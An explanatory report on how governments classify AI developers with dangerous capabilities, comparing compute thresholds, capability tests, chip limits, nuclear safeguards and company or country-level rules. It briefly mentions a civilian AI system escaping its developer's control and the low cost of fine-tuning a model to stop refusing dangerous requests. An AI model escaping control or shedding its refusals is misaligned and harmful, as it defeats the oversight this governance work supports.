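# How AI developers with dangerous capabilities are classified when they operate outside reporting and inspection

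## What it means to be outside a reporting regime

A reporting regime is a set of binding or voluntary rules under which the developers of a technology, or the states that host them, report their activities to an outside body or admit its inspectors. For artificial intelligence (AI), such regimes are new and patchy. A developer, meaning the company, state body or other organisation that trains and controls an AI model, may hold a dangerous capability and still owe no report to anyone. A dangerous capability here is an ability of an AI system that could cause or materially assist large-scale harm, such as an advanced cyberattack or the making of a biological weapon. Governments that want to act on such developers have to classify them first, because a company that never signed a pledge seems to call for different treatment from one that signed and then lied.

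There appears to be no common name for these developers in writing on AI governance. Authors use "rogue", the obvious candidate, for other things. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) warn of "malicious rogue actors", meaning people who would misuse AI, regardless of their status under any set of rules.

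### Reporting, inspection and safety measures

Reporting means that the developer tells an outside body things such as which model it is training, what the model can do, and what has gone wrong. Inspection means that the outside body finds out for itself by testing the model, reading records or visiting the site. Safety measures are what the developer does to make harm less likely, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, guarding it against theft, or keeping a reliable way to shut it down. A developer can have any of these without the others. For example, a company may have excellent security and tell nobody about it, or keep having incidents even though it reports each one on time.

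Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a kind of inspection without safety measures. The order, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directed agencies to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. It does not call for any change to the model, whatever the testers find. Section 3(c) bars officials from reading that part of the order as authority for mandatory licensing, so a bad result gives them no new power to hold back a release.

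Utah state representative Doug Fiefia told a panel that a bill he sponsors would make AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His summary doesn't mention inspectors, but protecting employees would partly serve the same purpose by giving the state a second way to learn what a company left out of its reports.

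In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made similar distinctions when they divided an international body's possible rulemaking and enforcement work into four tasks. These were setting safety standards, helping developers and regulators apply them, monitoring compliance through audits, evaluations and licences, and controlling inputs such as computing power and data. Unlike the other three, controlling inputs can work without the developer's cooperation. A government that restricts the sale of advanced chips constrains even a company that has never filed a report. When Ho and colleagues matched existing international efforts to these tasks, they found standards bodies working on safety standards and export controls limiting inputs, but they listed no one under monitoring compliance.

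### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear weapons provide the longest record of states inside and outside such a regime. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, is a bargain between two classes of member. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promise not to pass the weapons on and to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament, with no deadline. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and is offered technical cooperation on civilian nuclear power in return. Carl Robichaud, a nuclear specialist at the funder Longview Philanthropy, writes in a 2023 history for the magazine Asterisk that France and China stayed out at first. He counts 191 signatories and nine countries with nuclear weapons. The four beyond the original five are India, Pakistan and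 Israel, which never joined, and North Korea, which joined and later announced its withdrawal.

A member of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material and facilities, and the agency checks through accounting, monitoring and visits that none of the material goes to weapons. The treaty does not impose these checks, called nuclear safeguards, on the five recognised weapon states. Inspectors who work from a state's declaration can easily miss what the state leaves out. In the 1990s the agency discovered that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had run a covert weapons programme. It responded with the Additional Protocol, a stricter agreement that gives inspectors more data and more timely access. The protocol binds only the states that accept it, of which there were 140 when Robichaud wrote. He stresses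 that the IAEA cannot impose any condition on a state without its acceptance.

### AI regimes at the end of 2026

AI has nothing comparable, and Robichaud gave one reason in the same history. The IAEA can do its job because specialists agree on which activities lead toward a bomb and how to monitor them. There was no such agreement about which AI activities are unsafe. Separating military from peaceful uses would not be enough either, because safety researchers worry just as much about a civilian system that escapes its developer's control.

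AI developers are subject to a mixture of laws and voluntary commitments. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market to notify the European Commission and report serious incidents, and it allows the Commission to evaluate the models itself. Some American states have their own laws, such as California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. As of 2 December 2026, Congress had passed no comprehensive federal law, and the House bill closest to a national standard, the FRONTIER Act, was being revised so that stronger state laws would survive it, according to Keith's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Federal testing therefore remains voluntary. The White House announced on 3 August that it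 had finished the testing framework required by Executive Order 14409, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using it, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). The Commerce Department's testing centre, now called CAISSI, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. An outsider would therefore struggle to tell which developers are taking part in federal testing or what the testers have found.

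Company pledges make up the rest. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *AISN #83*. The signatories have since agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of December and to set up minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An independent committee of each company's board is to review compliance. These arrangements are closer to inspection than to reporting, but the company picks and pays the auditor, and none of the milestones Reuters lists includes a report to a government body.

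The Paris call for AI safety and security, which France led in November 2026, is more of a reporting pledge. Ten AI companies and a handful of governments initially endorsed it. The companies promised some independent testing and early warning of trouble, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The pledge is not binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology-law scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* that he did not object to the text but that "it will never work" without regulators to follow it up.

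No binding global inspection regime was in force at the start of December 2026, so far as public reporting shows. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024, but it needs five ratifications, and two years later only the EU had deposited one, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). Once in force, the convention would create a conference of the parties to interpret the text and follow its implementation, but the conference would not be a court and could not impose sanctions. Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed a treaty in July 2026 to found that organization, which is too few for a global regime, whatever powers they give it. Twenty-two political leaders asked UN members in September 2026 to explore an institution that could set standards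 and enable verification. Their statement creates no agency and no mandatory testing, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* lists neither the United States nor China among the signatories.

The United States and China plan to exchange testing practices and notify each other directly of serious incidents through a bilateral dialogue, according to UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*. That would be reporting between governments, and the published plans include no inspection. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so an inspection treaty that includes the United States looks unlikely soon.

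### Two questions and five answers

Classifying a developer means asking whether it has a dangerous capability and what its relationship to the reporting regime is. The answers can vary independently. For example, a start-up that trains small translation models may have signed no agreement, but this is no cause for concern because it has no dangerous capability.

Early forecasters of nuclear spread did not separate whether a state could build a bomb from whether it would. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country physically able to make a bomb had so far resisted making one. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s. According to Robichaud, most countries weighed the costs and benefits and decided against a bomb, though about two dozen keep some of the ability to build one as a hedge.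 A state's technical ability turned out to be a poor predictor of whether it would build a bomb or which agreements it would sign.

The table lists five answers to the question of standing. This division is the report's own and does not come from any treaty or statute. A developer can fit more than one row.

| Standing | Meaning | AI example | Nuclear example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never joined | It has not accepted the rules | Google and Meta, toward the Paris call | India, toward the NPT |
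| Not required to report | The regime exists, but its duties do not reach this activity | Hypothetical: a developer below the size threshold in the proposed FRONTIER Act | The United States, whose warheads the NPT leaves outside IAEA inspection |
| Concealing or in breach | It accepted a duty and is not meeting it | Hypothetical: a signatory of the Paris call that hides a serious incident | Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War |
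| Withdrawn | It accepted the rules and then left | Hypothetical: a company that renounces the White House Accord | North Korea |
| Labelled a threat because of who it is | A government has singled it out for its nationality, ties or character | Alibaba and Tencent, on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies | Iran, one of the "rogue states" of US policy in the 1990s |

Three of the AI examples are hypothetical because the FRONTIER Act is still a bill and the two pledges are only weeks or months old. Breach is also hard to establish, because a finding of non-compliance needs someone with the authority to make it, and BetaKit notes that it is not yet clear how anyone will enforce the Paris commitments. If a signatory hid an incident, critics could accuse it of breaking its word, but there would be no body comparable to the IAEA to check.

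The last row fits poorly with the others because a label may describe neither what a developer has built nor what it has failed to report. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Alibaba and Tencent are both now on the Pentagon's list. Companies are listed for alleged links to China's military, not on the basis of any test of their models. The row is still needed because governments act on such labels.

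Whether a developer is outside also depends on the regime, so calling Meta "outside" is incomplete without naming one. Google and Meta signed the White House Accord but had not signed the Paris call when BetaKit reported on it. Mistral, a French developer, and Cohere, a Canadian one, signed the Paris call but are not among the Accord's six signatories. Anthropic and OpenAI signed both. None of these signatures affects a company's duties under the EU's AI Act, which apply to the models it offers in Europe whether or not it consents.

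Whether a developer has a dangerous capability and whether it reports to the government are separate questions, but in practice the answer to the first can depend on the second. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency decides, with the help of a classified benchmarking process, whether a model's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model". If the model is still under development, this assessment depends on the developer coming forward. A developer that does not come forward may have the same capability, but the government would have to learn of it from intelligence, an employee who speaks up, or the model's behaviour after release.

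## Criteria for a dangerous capability

Governments usually cannot observe a dangerous capability before a developer has trained the model, so they use other measures to decide which developers to cover. Most laws use the amount of training computation. Executive Order 14409 relies on tests of the model. The treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted in 2025 adds a limit on how many AI chips anyone may hold without monitoring. Each of these measures leaves out some dangerous developers and includes some harmless ones.

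### Training compute

Engineers measure training computation, or "compute", in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. Lawmakers write the totals as powers of ten because they are so large. A training run of 10^26 FLOP uses ten times as much compute as a run of 10^25.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer can contest this by arguing that its model poses no such risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below this threshold on other grounds, such as its benchmark results or its number of users.

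American legislators have mostly set the threshold at 10^26 training operations. California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a general-purpose model above that threshold, and puts the heaviest duties on those that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, counting their affiliates. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to resemble California's law, uses the same two figures. Illinois's SB 315 also pairs a compute test with a revenue test. A Utah bill that died in the state senate this year did the same, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would cover only developers training above 10^26 operations, as Broadband Breakfast reported in November. The state thresholds matter in the meantime because the main federal attempts to override state AI laws have come from an executive order, a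 policy framework and a proposed agency statement. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast points out in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The MIRI draft treaty sets much lower thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) leaves training below 10^22 FLOP unrestricted, requires a report before any run between 10^22 and 10^24, and bans anything larger. It sets a separate cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models. Runs in the middle band require more than a report. In the first published version, MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a run could go ahead if the treaty's agency did not respond within 30 days. The later version requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.

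| Rule | Status | Compute test | Other test |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP | The Commission may designate smaller models |
| California SB 53 | In force | Above 10^26 | Heaviest duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Above 10^26 | Above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary | None | Classified threshold for cyber capability |
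| MIRI draft treaty | Proposal | Report from 10^22 to 10^24, ban above | Monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalent chips |

The case for using training compute as a criterion is mostly practical. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will take before starting it, and large runs need expensive hardware that leaves records. Scher and colleagues write that they would rather limit training by what the resulting model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that in advance. They also prefer numerical caps because a number leaves less room for dispute than a description. They cite as a precedent the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

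Renting the chips for a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million, compared with $14 million for a 10^25 run and $1.4 million for a 10^24 run. These estimates are based on Nvidia's H100, the chip that the MIRI draft uses as its unit, which can perform about 990 trillion operations per second. In practice training might achieve 40% of that speed, in which case a 10^26 run takes about 70 million chip-hours. The estimates use a rent of $2 per chip-hour, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek assumed when it estimated the cost of its V3 model. They leave out salaries and failed experiments, but they suggest how many organisations could afford a run at each threshold. Only a handful of companies will spend $140 million on one run, whereas many start-ups and some university groups could find $1.4 million.

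### Cheaper training, fine-tuning and copies

A fixed compute threshold covers less each year because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three per year. On that trend, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about two years and 10^24 in about four. Some of the decline comes in sudden jumps. According to the same estimate, the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold by itself.

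Developers were already training capable models below the legal compute thresholds in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and they describe both models as near the frontier at the time. Both figures are at or below half the EU threshold, and California's threshold is at least 20 times higher than either. This suggests that a 10^26 threshold works best on the first company to reach a new capability, which usually uses the most computation, and less well on the companies that follow a year or two later. It doesn't mean that either model was dangerous.

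Lowering the threshold over time would help, and the head of the treaty body in the MIRI draft can lower it for 30 days without a vote. But each reduction brings in more developers whose models are harmless. Compute thresholds can also cover weak models, since a company that uses 10^26 operations on a badly designed training run falls under SB 53 even if the model is mediocre. The EU and California reduce this problem by covering only general-purpose models. The MIRI draft covers all AI training, so it makes exceptions for activities such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

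Compute thresholds can also miss fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that low-compute steps after the main training run can change what a model can do without crossing any threshold. SB 53 partly addresses this by adding the developer's own later training to the total. An outsider who downloads and modifies the model is harder to regulate. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, such a person normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training computation. For a 10^25 model, that would be about $4.7 million of chip time at the prices above, far more than it costs to train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

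Copying a model avoids the compute test. A trained model consists of its weights, a long list of numbers in a file, so anyone who steals or downloads the file has the model without having trained anything. In distillation, which falls between copying and training from scratch, a developer trains a cheaper model on the outputs of an expensive one. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered a distilled copy of a frontier model if making it cost more than $5 million in computation. That provision would cover a commercial rival, but a criminal group with stolen weights would spend nothing on training and meet no threshold.

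Revenue tests are meant to spare small companies the cost of compliance, and they indicate little about danger. An investor-funded laboratory with no product, or a state laboratory with no customers, could spend $140 million on a training run and earn almost nothing. California's law still gives such a developer some duties, including incident reports, because its revenue test determines only which developers have the full set of duties. A law that applied only to developers above a revenue threshold would not cover it.

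### Tested capability

Testing the model seems to avoid these problems, because a good enough test will show that a model can break into a power grid's computers even if it was cheap to train or is a stolen copy. Executive Order 14409 takes this approach, using classified cyber tests to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".

People outside the process cannot tell where the threshold is. The order does not define the term, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted in July. In September, the White House had still not released the testing framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). De Mooy accepts that some technical details should stay secret but argues that a developer should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether its model will face review.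 She compares this to export controls on encryption, where the government published the key lengths that triggered the rules but kept its assessment methods classified.

The order's criterion covers only cyber capability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The criterion also misses any developer that declines to take part, as the Congressional Research Service warns.

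A capability test can also wrongly catch defenders, because finding a software flaw takes the same skill whether the finder plans to fix it or exploit it. The order allows for this by directing officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. "Covered" status is therefore a reason for the government to examine a model early and choose its first users carefully, and does not imply that the developer has done anything wrong.

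Developers do much of the testing themselves and often set the thresholds too. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels for cyber capability. A model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating an attack from start to finish against a reasonably well-defended target. It is "Critical" if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI wrote these definitions, which are sensible, and also decides when a model meets them. California's law formalises this arrangement by requiring large developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic capabilities, while letting them choose those thresholds.

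Company tests can still be informative. Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120B in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity by fine-tuning it, and reported that the result did not reach the High level in either field. This test is better than most because it anticipates what an outsider might do with the weights. However, a negative result shows only what one team achieved with the methods it had at the time, and someone with better methods could later draw more capability from the same weights.

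Self-testing creates a conflict of interest, because a company that finds a danger delays its own product. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more broadly that people should not accept high-stakes AI outputs on trust in an institution when they could ask for verifiable evidence. The White House Accord partly addresses this by bringing in outside auditors, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement names no common auditor or testing method. Two signatories could therefore test for the same capability in different ways and reach different answers, and an outsider would struggle to tell which was right.

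Events in 2026 gave developers more reason to fear a high score on a capability test. De Mooy describes a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export-control order and a two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend a model "showing advanced cyber capabilities", and suggests that Congress consider how such actions affect companies' willingness to comply. This concern seems justified, because a criterion that depends on testing will discourage it if a candid result can take a product off the market and a company that never tests faces no penalty.

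De Mooy proposes using a public compute threshold as a first screen, then pairing it with capability tests, checks for major changes after training, and attention to how the developer releases the model. This is the most convincing of the current designs. A compute threshold is a good way to decide who must be tested because it is hard to dispute, but test results are more useful for deciding what should happen next. The combination would still miss anyone who obtained a model without training it.

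Any test needs a trained model, and by the time one exists, the developer may already be using it internally or a thief may have stolen its weights. Scher and colleagues put their limits on training because once someone has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe, governments have to control its use as well as its creation.

### The stock of chips

A government can count chips without relying on a developer's account of its own training. The MIRI draft requires any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips to be housed in a declared facility and monitored. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the threshold by accident.

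The chip limit and the training limit make sense only together, because the number of chips affects how long a training run takes. That time is the total FLOP divided by the product of the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed that training achieves. Sixteen H100s have a combined peak of 15,840 trillion operations per second. At 40% of that peak, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 158 million seconds, or five years, and a run of 10^22 FLOP takes about 18 days. The table repeats the calculation for larger numbers of chips and for the draft's 10^23 FLOP cap on further training of existing models.

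| H100 chips, at 40% of peak speed | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 1 month |

A ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP needs a limit on undeclared chips to make illegal runs too slow to be worthwhile. Someone with 1,000 undeclared chips could complete such a run in a month. With 16 chips, it would take five years, and the model would probably be obsolete by then.

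Five years is a high estimate, however. Scher and colleagues estimate two years for the same 16 chips, assuming 50% of peak speed and a less precise number format that doubles the speed of the hardware. A developer that switches to less precise numbers will finish sooner, but it cannot halve its reported total, because the draft counts either the operations actually performed or their equivalent in the standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

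The two limits also fit some of the draft's rules better than others. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that someone with 16 unmonitored chips could reach the reporting threshold in under three weeks. The table suggests a more serious gap in the cap on further training of existing models, because the same 16 chips would reach 10^23 FLOP in six months, or in about 73 days on the faster assumptions. A small group with an open-weight model and a harmful purpose could realistically do this. The chip limit hinders such a group much less than it hinders someone training a large model from scratch.

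Progress in training methods shortens these times. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold per year, then in three years 16 chips could take about 68 days to match what now requires a 10^24 run. Regulators could respond by cutting the training limit to 10^23, but 16 chips would reach that limit in six months. To restore the five-year delay, regulators would also have to cut the chip limit tenfold, to one or two chips. The draft therefore restricts research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues describe such a restriction as normally a bad idea but necessary here.

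A chip limit misses people who divide their hardware into small stocks. For example, ten groups with 16 chips each have 160 in total. The draft forbids networking small stocks into a larger cluster or rotating them among sites to defeat monitoring, and the later version adds a limit on total chip memory to make training across separate sites harder. Enforcing this requires finding the chips, which Scher and colleagues expect to become quite difficult for sites with fewer than 100. They chose 16 partly because a lower limit would be even less feasible to enforce.

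The draft's definition of a covered cluster also catches owners who are not AI developers. Its examples include "every supercomputer" and a single rack-sized Nvidia server, so a weather service would have to declare its machines along with the AI companies. This is tolerable if being covered means registration and monitoring, and the draft does let owners of large data centres keep their chips where they are. It would be much harder to defend if holding 17 chips were treated as evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence. The draft makes that inference only about training, where it presumes that anyone who breaks the limits without authorisation is aiming at superintelligence. Unlike the EU's presumption, this one has no procedure for rebutting it.

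### Nuclear yardsticks

Nuclear inspectors also use a threshold, the "significant quantity", which is the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the IAEA can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. These figures allow for material lost in manufacturing. Critics have long considered them too high, because the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium and later designs needed less.

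Even if the critics are right, the significant quantity has a firmer basis than any compute threshold because it is calculated from the material needed to make a bomb. No one can make the equivalent calculation for AI. Scher and colleagues say nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, so they chose low thresholds to be cautious. The nuclear figure is also more stable. Better bomb designs can reduce the material needed, but only to a physical minimum, whereas the compute needed for a given AI capability falls about threefold every year.

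The IAEA uses the significant quantity to guide how much missing material inspectors must be able to detect and how quickly. States generally have to account for smaller amounts too, so a state cannot exempt its plutonium by collecting it in 7-kilogram batches. Most of the AI thresholds, by contrast, exempt developers below them from any obligation, which gives developers a reason to stay just under them.

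The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is closer to a chip count, because it sorts states by the equipment they possess. It cannot enter into force until the 44 states named in its Annex 2 have ratified it. These states took part in the 1996 negotiations and appeared on IAEA lists of countries with nuclear power or research reactors. Having a reactor is a rough sign that a country might one day test a bomb, because it shows some nuclear expertise and perhaps provides a source of plutonium.

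The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty used a very rough criterion, the possession of nuclear reactors, to help decide which 44 states must ratify it before it can enter into force. Bangladesh and the Democratic Republic of the Congo are on the list because of small research reactors. The United Arab Emirates and Belarus are not, because the drafters fixed the list in 1996 and both countries started their first power reactors in 2020. Letting each of the 44 states block the treaty by itself was a more damaging mistake than the rough criterion. After Russia revoked its ratification in November 2023, nine of the required states had not ratified, including the United States, China and India, and the treaty could not enter into force. A broad criterion does little harm if the states it covers only have to fill in a form, but a lot if each of them gets a veto. An AI treaty that used chip stocks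 to decide whose ratification it needed could repeat this mistake, and its list would go out of date faster.

### Whether AI has an equivalent of fissile material

Sceptics of the nuclear comparison say AI has nothing that inspectors could count as the IAEA counts plutonium. Fissile material is physical, scarce and difficult to make, and a kilogram missing from one place has to be in another. A model's weights can be copied to a thousand places without changing the original, so an inspector who found every weight file where it should be would learn little about where the copies were. The same model may also write both marketing text and malicious software, which makes it hard to say what a dangerous stock would consist of.

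Supporters of inspection reply that governments should count the chips instead. Scher and colleagues stress that AI chips are expensive and specialised, that frontier training takes thousands of them, and that few companies can produce them. The MIRI draft would require each state to submit a register of its larger clusters within 120 days, with locations, quantities and serial numbers where available, and then to track new chips from the factory onward. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents.

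General use is the weaker of the sceptics' two arguments, because uranium also has civilian uses and the IAEA handles this by checking what states do with it. A similar check on chips is harder, since the same hardware can train a new model or run an old one and may switch between the two within minutes, but it does not look impossible. Scher and colleagues would start with on-site inspectors, and they estimate that chips able to reliably report their own use would take two to five years to develop.

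The point about copying is much stronger, and counting chips does not address it. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120B to run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, such as one H100. Training it took about five times the computation that the MIRI draft would allow, but anyone with its weights can run it on hardware far below the draft's limit. Scher and colleagues concede that governments cannot feasibly stop people from using models whose weights are already public, and aim to prevent large modifications instead. Their scheme therefore depends on acting before anyone releases or loses a model that is dangerous without further modification.

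Chips are also harder to track than the reply implies. Lau and colleagues report that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped provide China with advanced chips restricted by the United States. Nuclear material goes missing too, but inspectors know roughly how much of it a bomb requires, whereas the number of chips needed for a dangerous capability keeps falling as training becomes more efficient.

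On balance, chips are more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium than like the uranium itself. Counting them is a reasonable way to find out who could train a new frontier model in the next year or two. A model's weights are more like the enriched uranium, but inspectors have no way to count them. Nuclear inspectors can check both the equipment and the material, whereas AI inspectors could check only the chips and test whatever models they were allowed to see.

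## Classifying the company, the model or the country

Once a government has chosen its thresholds, it still has to decide whether to apply them to companies, models or countries. The choice would affect, for example, a company that trains a frontier model with tight security and honest tests in a country with no AI regulator. A rule about large companies would treat it like any other large developer. A rule about models would classify it by its test results. A rule about countries would place it outside reporting and inspection, along with everyone else who trains AI there, however careful it was.

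Researchers have developed versions of all three approaches, and in July 2026 the head of a leading laboratory added his own proposal. As far as public reporting shows, no government has fully adopted any of them, so they can only be compared by how they would work.

### Covering the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that American law should regulate large AI developers as organisations. Their sample statute would apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They define frontier work as training models meant to handle a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as a typical person, or better. The $1 billion threshold is an illustration, and they would also consider a test based on computing costs alone.

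A threshold of $1 billion is about seven times the estimated cost of renting chips for one training run of 10^26 FLOP. A company could therefore complete several such runs in a year without reaching it, although salaries and failed experiments also count toward the total.

Models change too fast for a legal definition, which is one reason to classify the company instead. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, which owed much of its ability to reasoning at length before it answered. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think o1-mini almost certainly fell below the 10^26-operation threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that month. A test based on company spending would have covered OpenAI and every model it trained.

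Training computation is also hard to count. A regulator would have to decide whether to include the computation used to produce artificial training data, or a run that crashed and restarted from an earlier point. If a covered model designs a more efficient successor, it is unclear whether the successor should also be covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect states to answer such questions differently and think companies may exploit the answers to stay below the threshold.

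The best argument for company-level rules seems to be that some dangers do not come from any particular model. A company might let a foreign government steal a secret training method, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, where a safe product can suddenly become risky when internal procedures fail. Drug regulators can concentrate on the product because a medicine already shipped rarely becomes more dangerous when something changes at the manufacturer.

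Such rules would also simplify reporting. A company could regularly disclose any new capabilities it had found, and nobody would have to define when a modified model counted as a new one. The company would have less reason to avoid testing, because a bad result would not bring it under the law.

The obvious way to evade a spending test is to divide the spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and banking regulators already have ways to look through such arrangements, and that with so few companies at the frontier, the trick would be easy to spot. They are less confident about what happens if dangerous capabilities spread and models well behind the frontier could help someone make a biological weapon. They admit they have no very good answer, though they recommend heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. A spending test therefore has the same weakness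 as a compute threshold when applied to companies behind the frontier.

California's SB 53 is a compromise between classifying the model and classifying the company, since a model's training compute triggers duties that apply to the whole developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider that kind of mixture a sensible intermediate step.

### Certifying the country

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that national regulators examine companies and that a new body, the International AI Organization, certify countries. Governments would first agree on minimum standards. In one version, each country would license the training of models above roughly 10^24 FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The organisation would check whether each country had written the standards into law and could enforce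 them. The scheme would not cover military or intelligence projects.

This division of labour keeps international staff out of the most advanced laboratories. Inspectors may need to see training methods that rivals would want, and Trager and colleagues think leaks would be likely if an international body did the inspecting. A country without enough expertise could ask the organisation to monitor its companies directly, but the country would still have to impose any penalties itself.

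Certification would matter because of trade. Certified countries would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making both bans a condition of certification. Governments usually prefer to leave sanctions to one another because imposing them is costly, but under this rule a government that kept trading would risk losing its own certification. The arrangement would be fragile, however, because it depends on a few large markets. Trager and colleagues warn that if one left, it could set off a wider collapse.

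They do not describe a procedure for the organisation to withdraw certification. The standards imply that a country could lose it by repealing the required laws or by no longer acting against companies that break them. The Financial Action Task Force, one of the bodies on which they model the organisation, publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering.

A closer precedent is aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates how well other countries oversee their airlines, not the airlines themselves. The FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021, and Mexican airlines, whatever their own safety records, could not add new routes to the United States until the FAA restored the rating in September 2023.

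A leading AI power would be harder to decertify. Trager and colleagues suggest that the organisation might reserve board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for those most advanced in nuclear technology. The seats would encourage these countries to join, but also give them a say in any decision to decertify them.

### Withholding chips from the country

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes making access to advanced chips the main reward for compliance. An International AI Agency would set standards for safe and secure frontier training and monitor whether countries met them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, participating countries would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that had not been found compliant. This rule is based on Article III of the NPT, which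 restricts exports of nuclear material and processing equipment to countries that do not accept nuclear safeguards.

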